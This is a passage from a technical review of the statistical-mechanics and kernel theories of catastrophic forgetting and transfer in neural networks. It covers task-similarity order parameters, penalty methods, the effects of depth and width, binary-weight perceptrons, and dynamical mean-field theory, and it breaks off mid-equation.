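To vary the three measures separately, Shan and colleagues built artificial tasks from greyscale CIFAR-100 images. Each task has 2,000 images with random labels. A tenth of them, the targets, have the label +1 or −1, and the remaining distractors have the label 0, so the network must learn to output nothing for them. Three controls set the relation between tasks:

- ρ_shared is the fraction of all images that the tasks share.
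- ρ_target is the fraction of targets that they share.
- ρ_flip, between 0 and 0.5, sets how often the label of a shared target changes sign.

Targets are rare so that the first two controls can vary almost independently. For example, with ρ_shared = 0.5, the tasks share 1,000 images, which can include all 200 targets or none.

If all images had features at right angles to one another, γ_feature would equal ρ_shared and γ_RF would equal ρ_target. If a fraction d of the shared targets also had opposite labels in the two tasks, γ_rule would be ρ_target(1 − 2d), and forgetting would be 4dρ_target. For example, with 100 shared targets out of 200 and d = 0.25, the network reverses its answer on 25 targets. Each reversal adds a squared error of 4, so F = 25 × 4 / 200 = 0.5, which matches the formula.

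The measured values followed the same pattern even though features of real images overlap. In a network with ten hidden layers, γ_feature depended only on ρ_shared, and γ_RF depended mainly on ρ_target. ρ_target also set an upper limit on γ_rule, and γ_rule fell to about 0 at ρ_flip = 0.5, where the labels of shared targets are unrelated.

Across many settings of the controls, each averaged over 40 random draws, forgetting closely followed 2(γ_RF − γ_rule) and did not depend on γ_feature. Shan and colleagues also ran a linear regression of forgetting on all three measures, then removed each in turn. Removing γ_feature barely changed the variance explained.

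The close match to the formula is weaker evidence than it looks, because both the forgetting and the measures came from the same frozen-feature kernels. The test could refute only the assumption that the tasks are symmetric. The agreement with the full theory, in which training also changes the hidden weights, is more informative. The comparison with single-head networks trained by gradient descent used fully scrambled MNIST and did not vary the three measures independently.

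γ_feature does matter in some cases. If the subspaces do not overlap, γ_RF must be 0 and there is no forgetting. In the one-example case, γ_feature is c² and fully determines γ_RF. In the target-distractor tasks, the two measures can vary separately because nine tenths of the images have the label 0, so sharing more images mostly adds overlap that neither rule depends on. In an ordinary two-class dataset, every image has a nonzero label, so the two measures are more likely to rise and fall together.

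This may explain why the first version of the preprint, from July 2024, reached a different conclusion. In that version, Shan and colleagues used random inputs labelled by teacher networks and defined only two measures, the overlap of the inputs and the cosine between the rule vectors. Forgetting was greater when the inputs were more similar and smaller when the teachers were more similar. Their later tasks suggest that the forgetting came from the relevant part of the input overlap, which the earlier design could not isolate.

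Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found a compatible result in a linear teacher-student model. Similar input features combined with dissimilar readouts (high γ_RF and low γ_rule) were catastrophic for both retention and transfer. The newer measures can be computed for any pair of datasets, whereas the earlier notions of similarity were parameters of artificial tasks.

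On fully scrambled MNIST, learning task 1 did little harm to task 2. In a network with nine hidden layers, Shan and colleagues found that G(2,2) stayed close to 1 at every training-set size they tried, even though forgetting of task 1 increased with size. But Karakida and Akaho found that earlier learning could double the error on an unrelated second task. Their tasks draw inputs from the same distribution, so the rule learned on task 1 gives confident but wrong predictions on task 2. Scrambling the pixels makes the two tasks' inputs much less similar, so the old rule interferes less.

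### Longer sequences

A sequence of 15 tasks has 105 pairs, each with its own relation. To keep this manageable, Shan and colleagues gave every pair in a sequence the same statistical relation and followed forgetting of the first task. It rose approximately as

F(t,1) ≈ F_max (1 − exp(−(t − 1)/τ_F)).

F_max is the level at which forgetting eventually settles, and τ_F is the number of further tasks after which it has reached about 63 per cent of that level. The formula is an empirical fit to curves computed from the theory rather than a derived result. It was very accurate for the target-distractor tasks. For permuted images with very few shuffled pixels, average forgetting sometimes rose and then fell, and Shan and colleagues fitted only the data up to the maximum.

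Task sequences with the same forgetting after two tasks can diverge widely later on. The one-example case shows why. Let every task have one example with label 1, and let every pair of feature vectors have length 1 and dot product c. Applying the smallest-change rule repeatedly gives

F(t,1) = (1 − c)² [1 − (1 − c)^(t−1)]².

After two tasks this is c²(1 − c)², which is the same for c = 0.1 and c = 0.9. The conflict is therefore equal as well, but the two measures behind it have very different sizes:

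| c | γ_RF | γ_rule | F(2,1) | F(6,1) | F(11,1) | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.733 | 0.729 | 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each feature vector consists of a component common to all tasks and one specific to its task. With c = 0.9, the common component is large, and the network learns almost all of it on the first task. Later tasks require hardly any correction, so forgetting stops at once. With c = 0.1, each new task shares little with the earlier ones and requires a large correction. Only a tenth of each correction carries over to the first example, but these small changes are all in the same direction and add up over dozens of tasks.

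The formula for this example is the square of an exponential approach, so forgetting accelerates at first. The fitted curve cannot reproduce this acceleration, so the exponential form is not a general law, even within the frozen-feature model.

In the target-distractor sequences too, forgetting built up slowly to a high level when tasks were dissimilar and levelled off early at a low level when they were similar. Among sequences with F(2,1) below 0.05, τ_F fell as γ_RF rose, very steeply near γ_RF = 0 and more slowly after that, and depended only weakly on γ_rule and γ_feature. Shan and colleagues predicted F_max accurately from F(2,1) and τ_F. This is mainly a check on the fit, because setting t = 2 in the formula already gives F_max = F(2,1)/(1 − exp(−1/τ_F)). If F(2,1) is 0.04, for example, F_max is 0.10 for τ_F = 2 and 0.82 for τ_F = 20.

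*Metrics of Task Relations Predict Continual Learning Performance* (Shan, 2025), a conference abstract on the theory, associates larger projections of the rules onto the shared subspace with faster forgetting. The word "faster" can mislead, because when two sequences have the same small F(2,1), the one with the shorter τ_F ends up forgetting less. An experiment that stops after two or three tasks would miss this difference.

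Shan and colleagues suggest testing the prediction in animals. An animal would learn to sort simple stimuli into two classes in a series of tasks, with consistent rules to keep the conflict small. Forgetting should then accumulate over more tasks if the tasks use more distinct attributes. The prediction assumes that the animal uses one shared readout and that its brain has something like a penalty on changing connections.

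### When the penalty helps

The strength of the perturbation penalty λ matters much more for dissimilar tasks than for similar ones. At λ = 0, the network's output on the first example is the one given by the rule of task 2. In the one-example case this output is sc, so forgetting is (1 − sc)². Taking λ → ∞ multiplies forgetting by c², giving c²(1 − sc)². For equal labels and c = 0.1, forgetting drops from 0.81 to 0.008. For c = 0.9 it drops only from 0.01 to 0.008, because a network that learns task 2 from scratch already solves task 1 almost perfectly.

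Shan and colleagues found that among target-distractor tasks with F(2,1) below 0.05, the benefit of the penalty shrank as γ_RF increased, as in their permuted MNIST results from the previous section.

The penalty's benefit may not last over a long sequence of tasks. In the one-example case with equal labels, forgetting eventually settles at (1 − c)², the same value as without the penalty. This happens because the penalty only keeps the readout close to its most recent value, so the readout can still drift away from its value after task 1.

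How much forgetting depends on task similarity is partly due to the kind of penalty. Hiratani found that a uniform penalty like that of Shan and colleagues was much less robust to differences in similarity than one based on the full Fisher information. The Fisher penalty weighs a change in the weights by how much it alters the old outputs, and it improved retention at every level of similarity without reducing transfer. In the one-example case, a very strong Fisher penalty would prevent all forgetting for any c below 1, because the network could fit the second example by moving at right angles to the first. EWC uses a diagonal approximation, which ignores how changes in several weights combine, and it lost much of this robustness in Hiratani's model.

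Another approach is to change the features so that the tasks conflict less. Shan and colleagues attached a random context vector to every input, with a new vector for each task, and tested this on fully scrambled MNIST. In a network with one hidden layer, longer context vectors reduced forgetting considerably, but forgetting levelled off above zero. Hiratani studied a related method that activates different neurons for different tasks, and found that it improved retention but reduced transfer.

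## What depth does to forgetting

Adding hidden layers changes the features a network computes, and therefore every measure of how two tasks relate. Shan and colleagues calculated forgetting for networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 hidden layers, using the frozen-feature theory in the limit λ → ∞ with 2,000 images per task. They made permuted sequences from MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, and split sequences from EMNIST and CIFAR-100. They averaged each result over 50 random draws of the data.

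### Less forgetting at first, but for longer

In every sequence, F(2,1) fell steadily as the network got deeper. It was larger for split tasks than for permuted ones, and it grew with the permutation ratio. In the permuted sequences, the source of the images made little difference, so Shan and colleagues pooled those sequences.

The experiments on long sequences used only permuted tasks with 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the pixels shuffled, because forgetting can stay mild over many tasks only if it is small after two. The time constant τ_F rose with depth, so deeper networks went on forgetting over more tasks. The long-run level F_max changed much less with depth than F(2,1) did, and it may be lowest at an intermediate depth.

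The two trends can cancel in the fitted curve because F_max is roughly F(2,1) multiplied by τ_F when τ_F is large. If extra layers halve F(2,1) from 0.04 to 0.02 but double τ_F from 5 to 10, F_max only falls from 0.22 to 0.21. An experiment with two tasks would then show a large benefit of depth that mostly disappears over a long sequence.

The order parameters account for these trends. In split sequences, γ_rule is close to zero at every depth, as expected when the classes of different tasks are unrelated. Forgetting is then about 2γ_RF, which falls with depth. Heavily shuffled sequences behave the same way. In lightly shuffled sequences, γ_RF and γ_rule are nearly equal, and both fall as layers are added. The gap between them narrows, which lowers F(2,1), while the lower γ_RF goes with a longer τ_F, as it did in the target-distractor tasks.

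### Why extra layers separate the tasks

The ReLU kernel suggests why both measures fall. If we rescale it so that every image has an overlap of 1 with itself, each hidden layer turns an overlap c between two images into

k(c) = [√(1 − c²) + (π − arccos c) c] / π.

This function raises every overlap that is below 1. Even two images at right angles end up with an overlap of 1/π, or 0.32, because ReLU outputs are never negative, so the feature vectors all point in broadly the same direction. One might expect images that look more alike to interfere more.

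However, the differences between overlaps shrink faster than the overlaps' distances from 1. The slope of k is (π − arccos c)/π, which rises from ½ at c = 0 to 1 at c = 1, so a layer compresses differences between low overlaps the most. For example, if one pair of images has an overlap of 0.3 and another has 0.6, one layer raises the overlaps to about 0.48 and 0.68. The difference between them, as a fraction of the smaller overlap's distance from 1, falls from 0.43 to 0.38. After nine layers, the overlaps are 0.87 and 0.90, and the fraction is 0.20.

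All images thus acquire a large common component, and their remainders become increasingly orthogonal to one another. If half the labels are +1 and half are −1, the common component does not help tell the classes apart, so the network has to rely on the remainders.

A small calculation, which is not in Shan and colleagues' paper, turns this into forgetting. Suppose that each image has one counterpart in every other task, with the same label and an input overlap of 0.6, and that all other pairs of images overlap by 0.3. With balanced labels, the contribution of the common overlap sums to zero. The formulas for one example per task from the previous section then apply, with the ratio above in place of c:

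| Hidden layers | The two overlaps | Ratio | γ_RF | γ_rule | F(2,1) | Further tasks to reach half the final level | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 2.6 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.68, 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.052 | 0.029 | 0.045 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.77, 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 4.1 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.026 | 5.4 | 0.64 |

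With greater depth, both order parameters fall, forgetting after two tasks halves, and forgetting takes about twice as many tasks to build up. If the counterparts' labels are unrelated, as in split tasks, γ_rule averages zero and F(2,1) falls further, from 0.16 with one hidden layer to 0.04 with nine.

The example does not reproduce two of Shan and colleagues' findings. Its final level rises with depth, whereas they found little change. For nearly identical tasks, with an overlap of 0.95 between counterparts and 0 between all other pairs, its F(2,1) rises from 0.004 with one hidden layer to 0.025 with nine. Shan and colleagues found less forgetting in deeper networks even when only a few per cent of the pixels were shuffled. Real images partly resemble many others, so correcting the output for one image also disturbs the outputs for many images besides its counterpart. Depth weakens this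 wider disturbance too, which is probably why it still reduces forgetting when the tasks are nearly identical.

The benefit of depth depends on the nonlinearity. Shan and colleagues' formulas show that in a linear network with λ → ∞, extra layers only multiply the kernel by a constant, which cancels out of the predictor, so depth has no effect on forgetting. At finite λ, extra layers make the linear network forget old tasks faster.

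Freezing the hidden layers probably understates the effect of depth in the full theory. That theory uses the NTK from the second task on, and the NTK's ratio for the same two pairs of images is 0.33 with one hidden layer and 0.09 with nine. Shan and colleagues compared the full and simplified theories only at ten hidden layers, so their comparison does not show how the two differ in shallow networks.

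F also does not capture a possible drawback of depth. As depth increases, the remainder of a new image overlaps less with those of the training images, so in a very deep frozen network the outputs on new images shrink towards a constant. Such a network would keep its training images well separated and forget little about them, but it would have learned little that carries over to other images. This effect does not seem to dominate at nine layers. On fully shuffled MNIST, the test error on the task just learned still fell as Shan and colleagues added training images. The test error on the earlier task levelled off at around 2,000 images, which is why they chose that number.

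They also predict that if many stages of sensory processing in the brain protect old tasks, the neural representations of different tasks should be less similar at later stages. The kernel calculation suggests that testing this would be complicated, because the raw overlaps increase from layer to layer. The similarity between tasks declines only after one subtracts the common component.

### The check at nine layers

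Shan and colleagues compared the single-head theory with trained networks only at nine hidden layers, so their simulations of 15 fully shuffled MNIST tasks do not test the effect of depth. Networks trained with a uniform (L2) penalty came close to the theory, but those trained with plain gradient descent forgot more than it predicted. Plain gradient descent stopped once the mean squared error on the current task was below 0.001, while the networks with the L2 penalty trained for much longer to approximate the smallest change that fits the new task.

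The uniform penalty, which has no record of which weights matter, did about as well as the better version of online EWC. Online EWC keeps such a record, and after each task it multiplies the old record by a decay factor before adding the latest task. It matched the uniform penalty with a factor of 1, which keeps the whole old record, but did worse with a factor of 0, which erases it. However, accuracy is a weak check on F, and Shan and colleagues claim only qualitative agreement with trained networks.

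They did vary the depth when they tested context vectors, the random vectors that identify each image's task for a single-head network. In the frozen-feature theory, these reduced forgetting much more with one hidden layer than with nine, where the network already forgot little without them. Context vectors and depth both make the features of different tasks less alike, so each helps less when the other is present. Neither reduced forgetting as much as giving each task its own readout.

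For multi-head networks, the evidence on depth comes from comparing networks with one and two hidden layers, trained by gradient descent. Adding the second layer slightly worsened anterograde interference.

### Trained networks often show no benefit

Experiments on depth have mostly disagreed with the prediction. In 2022, Seyed Iman Mirzadeh and co-workers reported that widening a network reduced forgetting but deepening it did not. According to *The Importance of Being Lazy*, they found that extra depth worsened overall performance on the task sequence.

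Shan and colleagues describe their result as consistent with a 2022 report in which Vinay Ramasesh, Aitor Lewkowycz and Ethan Dyer found less forgetting in larger networks. That report offers only weak support. Size helped in networks that had been pretrained (trained on a large general dataset before the task sequence began), but not in networks trained from scratch. The larger networks' advantage also may not come from depth.

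Part of the disagreement may come from features changing during training. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan proved in 2022 that adding layers makes the NTK change more during training, under both the lazy scaling and the usual rich one. *The Importance of Being Lazy* finds that networks whose features change more tend to forget more, and uses this to explain Mirzadeh's result. On this account, depth has two opposing effects, because it separates the tasks in the initial random features but also makes the features change more. Shan and colleagues' depth study includes only the first effect, because it freezes the hidden layers.

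*The Importance of Being Lazy* also reports a test that holds the second effect roughly constant, using a newer scaling that keeps the amount of feature learning the same as layers are added. Forgetting did not change with depth. This fits the idea that moving features caused the harm, but the benefit that the frozen theory predicts did not appear. The evidence is preliminary, and the networks were in the rich regime, where the frozen theory is not guaranteed to hold.

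The theory describes plain fully connected networks, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* mainly uses residual networks, in which skip connections add each layer's input to its output. In a residual network, the overlap between two images moves only part of the way from c to k(c) at each layer. Nine residual layers should therefore separate tasks less than nine plain ones, even with frozen features.

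The studies also measure different things. Mirzadeh's group used the average drop in accuracy between the time a network learns a task and the end of the sequence. This drop depends on how well the network first learned the task, because a network that reached 60 per cent has less accuracy to lose than one that reached 90. *The Importance of Being Lazy* divides by the initial accuracy to correct for this. F is measured from a perfect fit and includes every change in the outputs, so depth could lower F without changing the drop in accuracy.

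More recent work has not settled the question. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect slower convergence in deeper networks. It covers networks where multiplying all the weights by a factor s multiplies the output by s^r. For a ReLU network without offsets, r is the number of layers of weights. The paper describes sequential training as a series of projections, each onto the set of weights that solve the current task with a sufficient margin. Near a solution, convergence slows as the ratio r/G falls, where G is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how steeply a function can change. Adding layers tends to lower this ratio.

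The paper proposes this mechanism to explain Guha and Lakshman's 2024 finding that deeper networks forget more. The mechanism does not contradict the kernel calculation, because a network can approach a solution more slowly and still forget less after the second task. It also concerns weights that move through a nonconvex landscape, which the frozen-feature theory leaves out.

*Same Methods, Different Rankings* (2026) distinguishes a network's depth from the number of layers that are trained. It argues that the number of trained layers affects how standard continual-learning methods compare with one another, and it cites evidence that wide, shallow networks forget less than deep ones. Practitioners often freeze the early layers to reduce forgetting, and Shan and colleagues' simplified network is the extreme case, in which only the readout is trained. Their result predicts the effect of adding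 frozen layers, while most experiments on depth add trained ones. Training only the readout of fully connected ReLU networks with different numbers of random layers would test the prediction directly. Unfreezing the layers one by one would then show whether and when the benefit of depth disappears.

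## Coupling an old task to a new one: transfer and binary weights

In 1995 Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi introduced a method for studying spin glasses, which are magnets with random, fixed forces between their atoms. A spin glass can stay stuck in a state for a long time even though states of lower energy exist. To find the states where it gets stuck, Franz and Parisi took a typical state as a reference and calculated the free energy of a second copy held at a chosen distance from it. This quantity, the Franz–Parisi potential, also applies to a network that has learned one task and is now learning another.

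### A second system at a fixed distance from the first

The free energy of a system is −(1/β) ln Z, where Z is its partition function. It is low when many low-energy states are available. The calculation has two stages, which Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues (2016), in *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision*, set out for a simple network. One draws a reference state W̃ from the Gibbs distribution of the first system, then computes the free energy of the second system over all states W at distance d from W̃. Apart from the factor −1/β, the average over references is

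Φ(d) = ⟨ln Z(W̃, d)⟩, with Z(W̃, d) = Σ exp(−βE(W)) over all W at distance d from W̃.

In sequential learning, W̃ stands for the weights after task 1 and E for the cost of task 2. Φ(d) then describes how well a network can solve task 2 at a distance d from W̃. Suppose the two-weight network from the earlier sections ends task 1 at (½, ½). Task 2 requires w_1 = 0, so no exact solution is closer than ½.

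The potential also preserves the order of the tasks, because the average is outside the logarithm and so the reference does not adapt to the second task. Dividing by Z at each step serves the same purpose in Shan and colleagues' chain.

One can add the perturbation penalty (λ/2)‖W − W̃‖² to the exponent instead of fixing the distance. Each value of λ then sets a typical distance, which decreases as λ increases.

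### The old task as a field on each weight

In *Statistical mechanics of continual learning* (2022), Li, Huang and colleagues applied the potential to a perceptron, a network without hidden layers. It has D weights ξ_i, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of Σ ξ_i x_i. Two teachers of the same kind supply the labels. Their overlap V, the fraction of matching weights minus the fraction of opposite ones, measures how similar the tasks are. The student has only one output, so it cannot satisfy both teachers unless they are identical.

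Binary weights cannot change in small steps, so Li and colleagues train the probabilities of their values instead. Weight i is +1 with probability (1 + m_i)/2. Its average value m_i, the magnetisation, is 0 when both values are equally likely and ±1 when the weight is fixed. The loss for task 1 is the sum, over its examples, of the negative log probability that weights drawn this way give the right label.

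Task 2 adds a term for each weight, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weight's new distribution has moved from its old one. Written out, it is

KL_i = −S(m_i) − h_i m_i + constant, with h_i = ½ ln[(1 + m_i,old) / (1 − m_i,old)],

where S(m_i) is the entropy of the weight, a measure of its uncertainty. The term −h_i m_i has the same form as the energy of an atomic magnet in a magnetic field. The old task thus acts on each weight as a separate field, which is strong where the network was sure of the weight. For an old magnetisation of 0.1 the field is 0.1, and for 0.9 it is 1.5. Lowering the magnetisation by 0.2 costs about 0.02 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

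Four order parameters describe the student:

- q_d = Σ m_i²/D, which measures how decided the weights are
- q_0, the overlap between the magnetisations of two replicas
- r = Σ m_i b_i/D, the overlap with the weights b_i of a teacher
- p, the same overlap after rounding each m_i to +1 or −1

The test error is arccos(p)/π, which falls from 1/2 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1. After training on task 1 alone, p for the second teacher is V times p for the first. If V = 0.5, a student that has learned task 1 perfectly therefore starts task 2 with an error of 1/3. If it then learns task 2 perfectly, its error on task 1 rises to 1/3 as well.

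The replica calculation uses n copies of the student after task 1 and s copies after task 2, and ties all s copies to one of the n copies. Both n and s go to 0 at the end. Unlike Shan and colleagues, Li and colleagues have to assume that all replicas are statistically alike, and they caution that the assumption may fail at low temperature.

When the student learns a single task by training probabilities for its binary weights, the error falls continuously and reaches zero at about P/D = 1.7. Searching the binary weights directly produces an abrupt transition. Perfect generalisation becomes the favoured state at P/D = 1.245, but the search can remain trapped in states that generalise poorly up to P/D = 1.492. Training probabilities removes this trap but requires more data than either threshold.

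Negative V made the second task harder to learn and positive V made it easier, both in the theory and in simulations with 1,000 weights. Theory and simulation agreed well except near the transition. In simulations with 5,000 weights, V = 0.5 or 0.6, and three to four examples per weight, the agreement was excellent for both tasks, before and after the switch.

Forgetting was milder than under ordinary gradient descent, but the old task interfered with learning the new one. In simulations with unrelated teachers, the student's error on task 2 did not fall as low as when it learned task 2 alone. Multiplying the Kullback–Leibler term by 0.1 let the student learn task 2 from fewer examples but made its memory of task 1 much worse.

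### A learning rule for deeper binary networks

Li and colleagues also derived a training rule for networks with hidden layers. They write each magnetisation as m = tanh(βθ) and change θ by gradient descent. The gradient is

β(1 − m²)(βΔ + δ),

where δ is the error signal from the data and Δ is the latest change in θ. The factor 1 − m² is the uncertainty of the weight. It slows learning to about a fifth for m = 0.9 and a fiftieth for m = 0.99, compared with an undecided weight. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler term reduces to the penalty used in elastic weight consolidation.

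The deep version uses the previous training step as its reference, whereas the perceptron theory uses the end of the previous task. The deep version therefore needs no signal that the task has changed, but its βΔ term can only damp successive steps. The uncertainty factor is probably what protects old tasks over thousands of steps.

Li and colleagues compared the rule with metaplasticity, an earlier method for binary networks. It keeps a hidden continuous number behind each binary weight and makes the weight harder to flip as that number grows. The new rule forgot less and learned later tasks better in two settings, each averaged over five runs:

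- MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in either order, with hidden layers of 400 and 200 neurons
- five permuted versions of MNIST, with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 40 passes through the data per task

In the first setting, they also raised β from 1 to 12.5 or 17.5 at the switch, so this test did rely on knowing when the task changed. They compared the rule only with metaplasticity, so the result is encouraging for binary networks but doesn't show how the rule compares with methods for ordinary weights.

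### Passing on a hidden layer

A perceptron has no hidden features to transfer, so it cannot be used to study how width affects transfer. Ingrosso, Pacelli and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit*, a preprint published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2025. They train a network with one hidden layer on a source task, then train a second one on a target task, with the penalty λ tying its hidden weights to those of the first. At λ = 0, the second network learns from scratch. As λ goes to infinity, it keeps the first network's hidden layer unchanged, and values in between represent fine-tuning.

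Each network has its own readout, and λ does not act on the readouts. The setup therefore resembles a multi-head network. But the source network is kept as a separate copy, so this theory describes how task 1 helps or harms task 2, not how much of task 1 is forgotten.

The central quantity is the renormalised source–target kernel, Q_st K_st(x, x′). "Renormalised" refers to the factor Q_st, which depends on the training data of both tasks. K_st is the average overlap between the features of x in the target network and those of x′ in the source network. It depends on the input overlap x·x′/D multiplied by λ̃σ², where σ² is the variance of the hidden weights before training and λ̃ = λ/(λ + 1/σ²), as before. λ̃σ² is also the covariance between the weights of tasks 1 and 2 in Shan and colleagues' theory.

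One can rearrange the formula that Ingrosso and colleagues give for the test error to see what the kernel does. At zero temperature, the average output of the target network is

f(x) = g(x) + ΔK(x, X_2) ΔK(X_2, X_2)^(−1) [Y_2 − g(X_2)],

g(x) = Q_st K_st(x, X_1) [Q_s K_s(X_1, X_1)]^(−1) Y_1.

Here K_s is the source network's kernel, Q_s is its factor, and ΔK is the target network's kernel minus the part that comes from the source weights. The function g applies the rule of task 1 to new inputs as a first guess, which the target examples then correct, as in the chain of kernel regressions. Q_st sets the size of g, and transfer helps if g is closer to the right answers than zero is.

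Baglioni, Giambagli and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel shape renormalization explains output-output correlations in finite Bayesian one-hidden-layer networks*, study a single network with several outputs and show that the factors corresponding to Q_st are overlaps between the readout vectors of different outputs. After training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, these overlaps were very small at a load of 0.1. At a load of 1, the readouts for cars, ships and trucks had clearly negative overlaps, because the network must distinguish classes with similar features. By analogy, Q_st measures how far the target readout relies on the same hidden neurons as the source readout.

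Q_st can be negative. Reversing every label of the target task flips the signs of the target readout and Q_st but doesn't change the test error. In a single-head network, by contrast, opposite labels on the same inputs are the worst case.

### Too wide to transfer

As the width N grows with the number of examples fixed, Q_st goes to 0, so the first guess g vanishes and the prediction no longer depends on the labels of the source task. K_st does not vanish, so the network may still represent the inputs of the two tasks very similarly. Transfer also requires a link between the two readouts, which is missing here.

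A rough count explains this. Before training, the readout is a random vector whose squared length is of order N. Fitting P examples adds a learned part whose squared length is of order P, so the learned share is of order α = P/N, the load. The changes in the hidden weights are similarly small relative to their random initial values. In Shan and colleagues' single-head network, task 1 can influence task 2 at any width because the penalty ties the readouts together directly, whereas with separate readouts only the data can link the tasks.

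Ingrosso and colleagues calculated the effect for a pair of tasks made from EMNIST. The source task separates the letters A, B, E and L from C, H, J and S, and the target task replaces E with F and J with I. The source task has 800 examples and the target task has 100. At N ≈ 8,000, ten times the number of source examples, complete transfer improved the test error by less than 2 per cent compared with learning from scratch.

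Without coupling, the infinitely wide network performed best, but narrower networks coupled with λ of about 1 or more outperformed it. λ also changes the spread of the hidden weights, which could improve results without any transfer. But since the coupled networks outperformed even the best uncoupled one, at least part of their gain must come from the source task.

A network can therefore be too wide for one task to help the next. In lazy multi-head networks, the independence between heads that protects old tasks also prevents this transfer.

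### When the source task helps

The best coupling strength λ depends on what the tasks share. On the EMNIST pair, the test error fell as λ grew and then levelled off, so it was best to keep the source features. On a similar pair from CIFAR-10, with one of four classes replaced on each side, a network of width 500 did best at an intermediate λ, while one of width 1,000 did best at a very large λ. The input sizes also differed, so width may not be the only reason for the shift.

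Artificial data, with 800 source and 200 target examples, allowed a cleaner test. When the target task replaced 10 per cent of the source features, stronger coupling always helped. When it replaced half of them, freezing the hidden layer was no better than learning from scratch, and only fine-tuning near λ = 1 helped slightly.

The theory matched simulated networks well in these tests. Ingrosso and colleagues trained the networks with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that the weights sample the Gibbs distribution. The derivation treats certain sums over the training examples as Gaussian, which is exact for linear networks but only plausible for nonlinear ones. Ingrosso and colleagues expect the theory to fail when the number of examples approaches the total number of weights.

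A moderate width may also help only when target data are scarce. Baglioni and colleagues found that, on single tasks with common image data, carefully tuned ReLU networks of finite width did no better than the best infinite-width predictions. They conclude that feature learning in finite fully connected networks does little for generalisation in this setting.

### Transfer at infinite width when features move

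The loss of transfer comes from combining infinite width with lazy scaling. In *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) use the rich scaling instead. They train a network by gradient descent on the source task and then on the target task, with γ1 and γ2 as the respective values of the richness γ0.

Their simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and unlimited source data. Learning the source rule stretches the features along one direction, by an amount χ = √(1 + γ1²) − 1. With the features then frozen, the test error on the target task, relative to learning it from scratch, is

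G(2,2) = 1 − c² + c²/(1 + χν)²,

where c is the cosine between the two rules and ν is the number of target examples divided by D. For χ = 3 and ν = 0.2, this gives 0.39 for identical rules, 0.85 for c = 0.5 and 1 for unrelated rules. G never exceeds 1, so pretraining cannot hurt in this case.

When source data are limited, the features also stretch along a random direction that reflects chance properties of the training set. If the target rule has even a small component in that direction, pretraining can hurt performance on the target task once target data are plentiful.

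Extremely rich pretraining is riskier still. As γ1 goes to infinity, all features collapse onto a single direction, and more target data no longer help. If the random part of this direction is unrelated to the target rule, pretraining does harm once the target task has more than c² times as many examples as the source task, or 81 per cent as many for c = 0.9. *Features are fate* reaches a compatible conclusion for deep linear networks, where transfer reliably beats training from scratch when the pretrained features represent the target task well, and the advantage is greatest when target data are scarce.

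Lauditi and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks with 20,000 hidden neurons. Pretraining on 10,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes lowered the test error on two other classes, learned from 200 images, at every γ2 they tried. The width was only twice the number of source images, so a lazy network might have shown some transfer too. The infinite-width theory predicted the measured errors well, which is stronger evidence than the transfer alone.

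The order of difficulty mattered in artificial tasks. Learning a linear function first helped the network learn its square. Pretraining on a fifth-degree polynomial did not help it learn a second-degree one, even though the two depended on similar input directions (c = 0.8), because the pretrained features contained fine detail that the simpler task did not need. In the linear-to-square case, a larger γ2 sped up early learning of the new task but made the network forget more of the old one. An intermediate value gave the best compromise.

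## Infinite width with moving features: dynamical mean-field theory

When features move, learning a new task can rewrite the features that an old task depends on. The kernel theories and the Gibbs calculation for a shared readout largely leave this out. Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) includes this effect by following gradient descent in an infinitely wide network. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) worked out the theory for a single task in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*. Jacopo Graldi, Alessandro Breccia and co-workers extended it to sequences of tasks in *The Importance of Being Lazy*.

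### One number from lazy to rich

The output of a network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = (1/(γ√N)) Σ a_i φ(h_i(x)), with h_i(x) = w_i·x/√D,

where w_i holds the input weights of neuron i, a_i is its readout weight and φ is the activation function. Setting γ = 1 gives the neural tangent parameterisation, which is equivalent to the default in the software library PyTorch. Setting γ = γ0√N, with γ0 fixed as the network widens, gives the maximal update parameterisation. The factor in front of the sum is then 1/(γ0N).

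The learning rate must also change, because dividing the output by γ makes its gradients γ times smaller. The effect of a training step on the output depends on the product of two gradients, so it shrinks by a factor of γ². Graldi and colleagues therefore multiply the learning rate by γ² = γ0²N, so that the output initially learns at the same speed for every γ0. The gradient of the output with respect to a hidden neuron's input h_i is of order 1/(γ√N), and multiplying it by γ² gives γ/√N = γ0. Each neuron's input therefore moves by an amount proportional to γ0 at any width. As γ0 goes to 0, the features freeze and training is lazy, while γ0 = 1 counts as rich.

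Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to a material under load. A small force stretches the material in proportion to the force and leaves its atomic structure intact, while a large force rearranges that structure.

Graldi and colleagues rescale γ in their finite networks so that the two parameterisations coincide at width 64 when γ0 = 1. On that scale, a network of width N in the neural tangent parameterisation has an effective γ0 of 8/√N, which is 0.5 at width 256 and 0.125 at width 4,096. Widening such a network also makes it lazier, and forgetting fell with width only in this parameterisation.

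### How one task acts on another

Let Δ_t(x) be the label of x minus the network's output at time t. In suitable units of time, the output for any input x, from any task, changes as

df(x)/dt = Σ_j S_j(t) Σ K_t(x, x′) Δ_t(x′),

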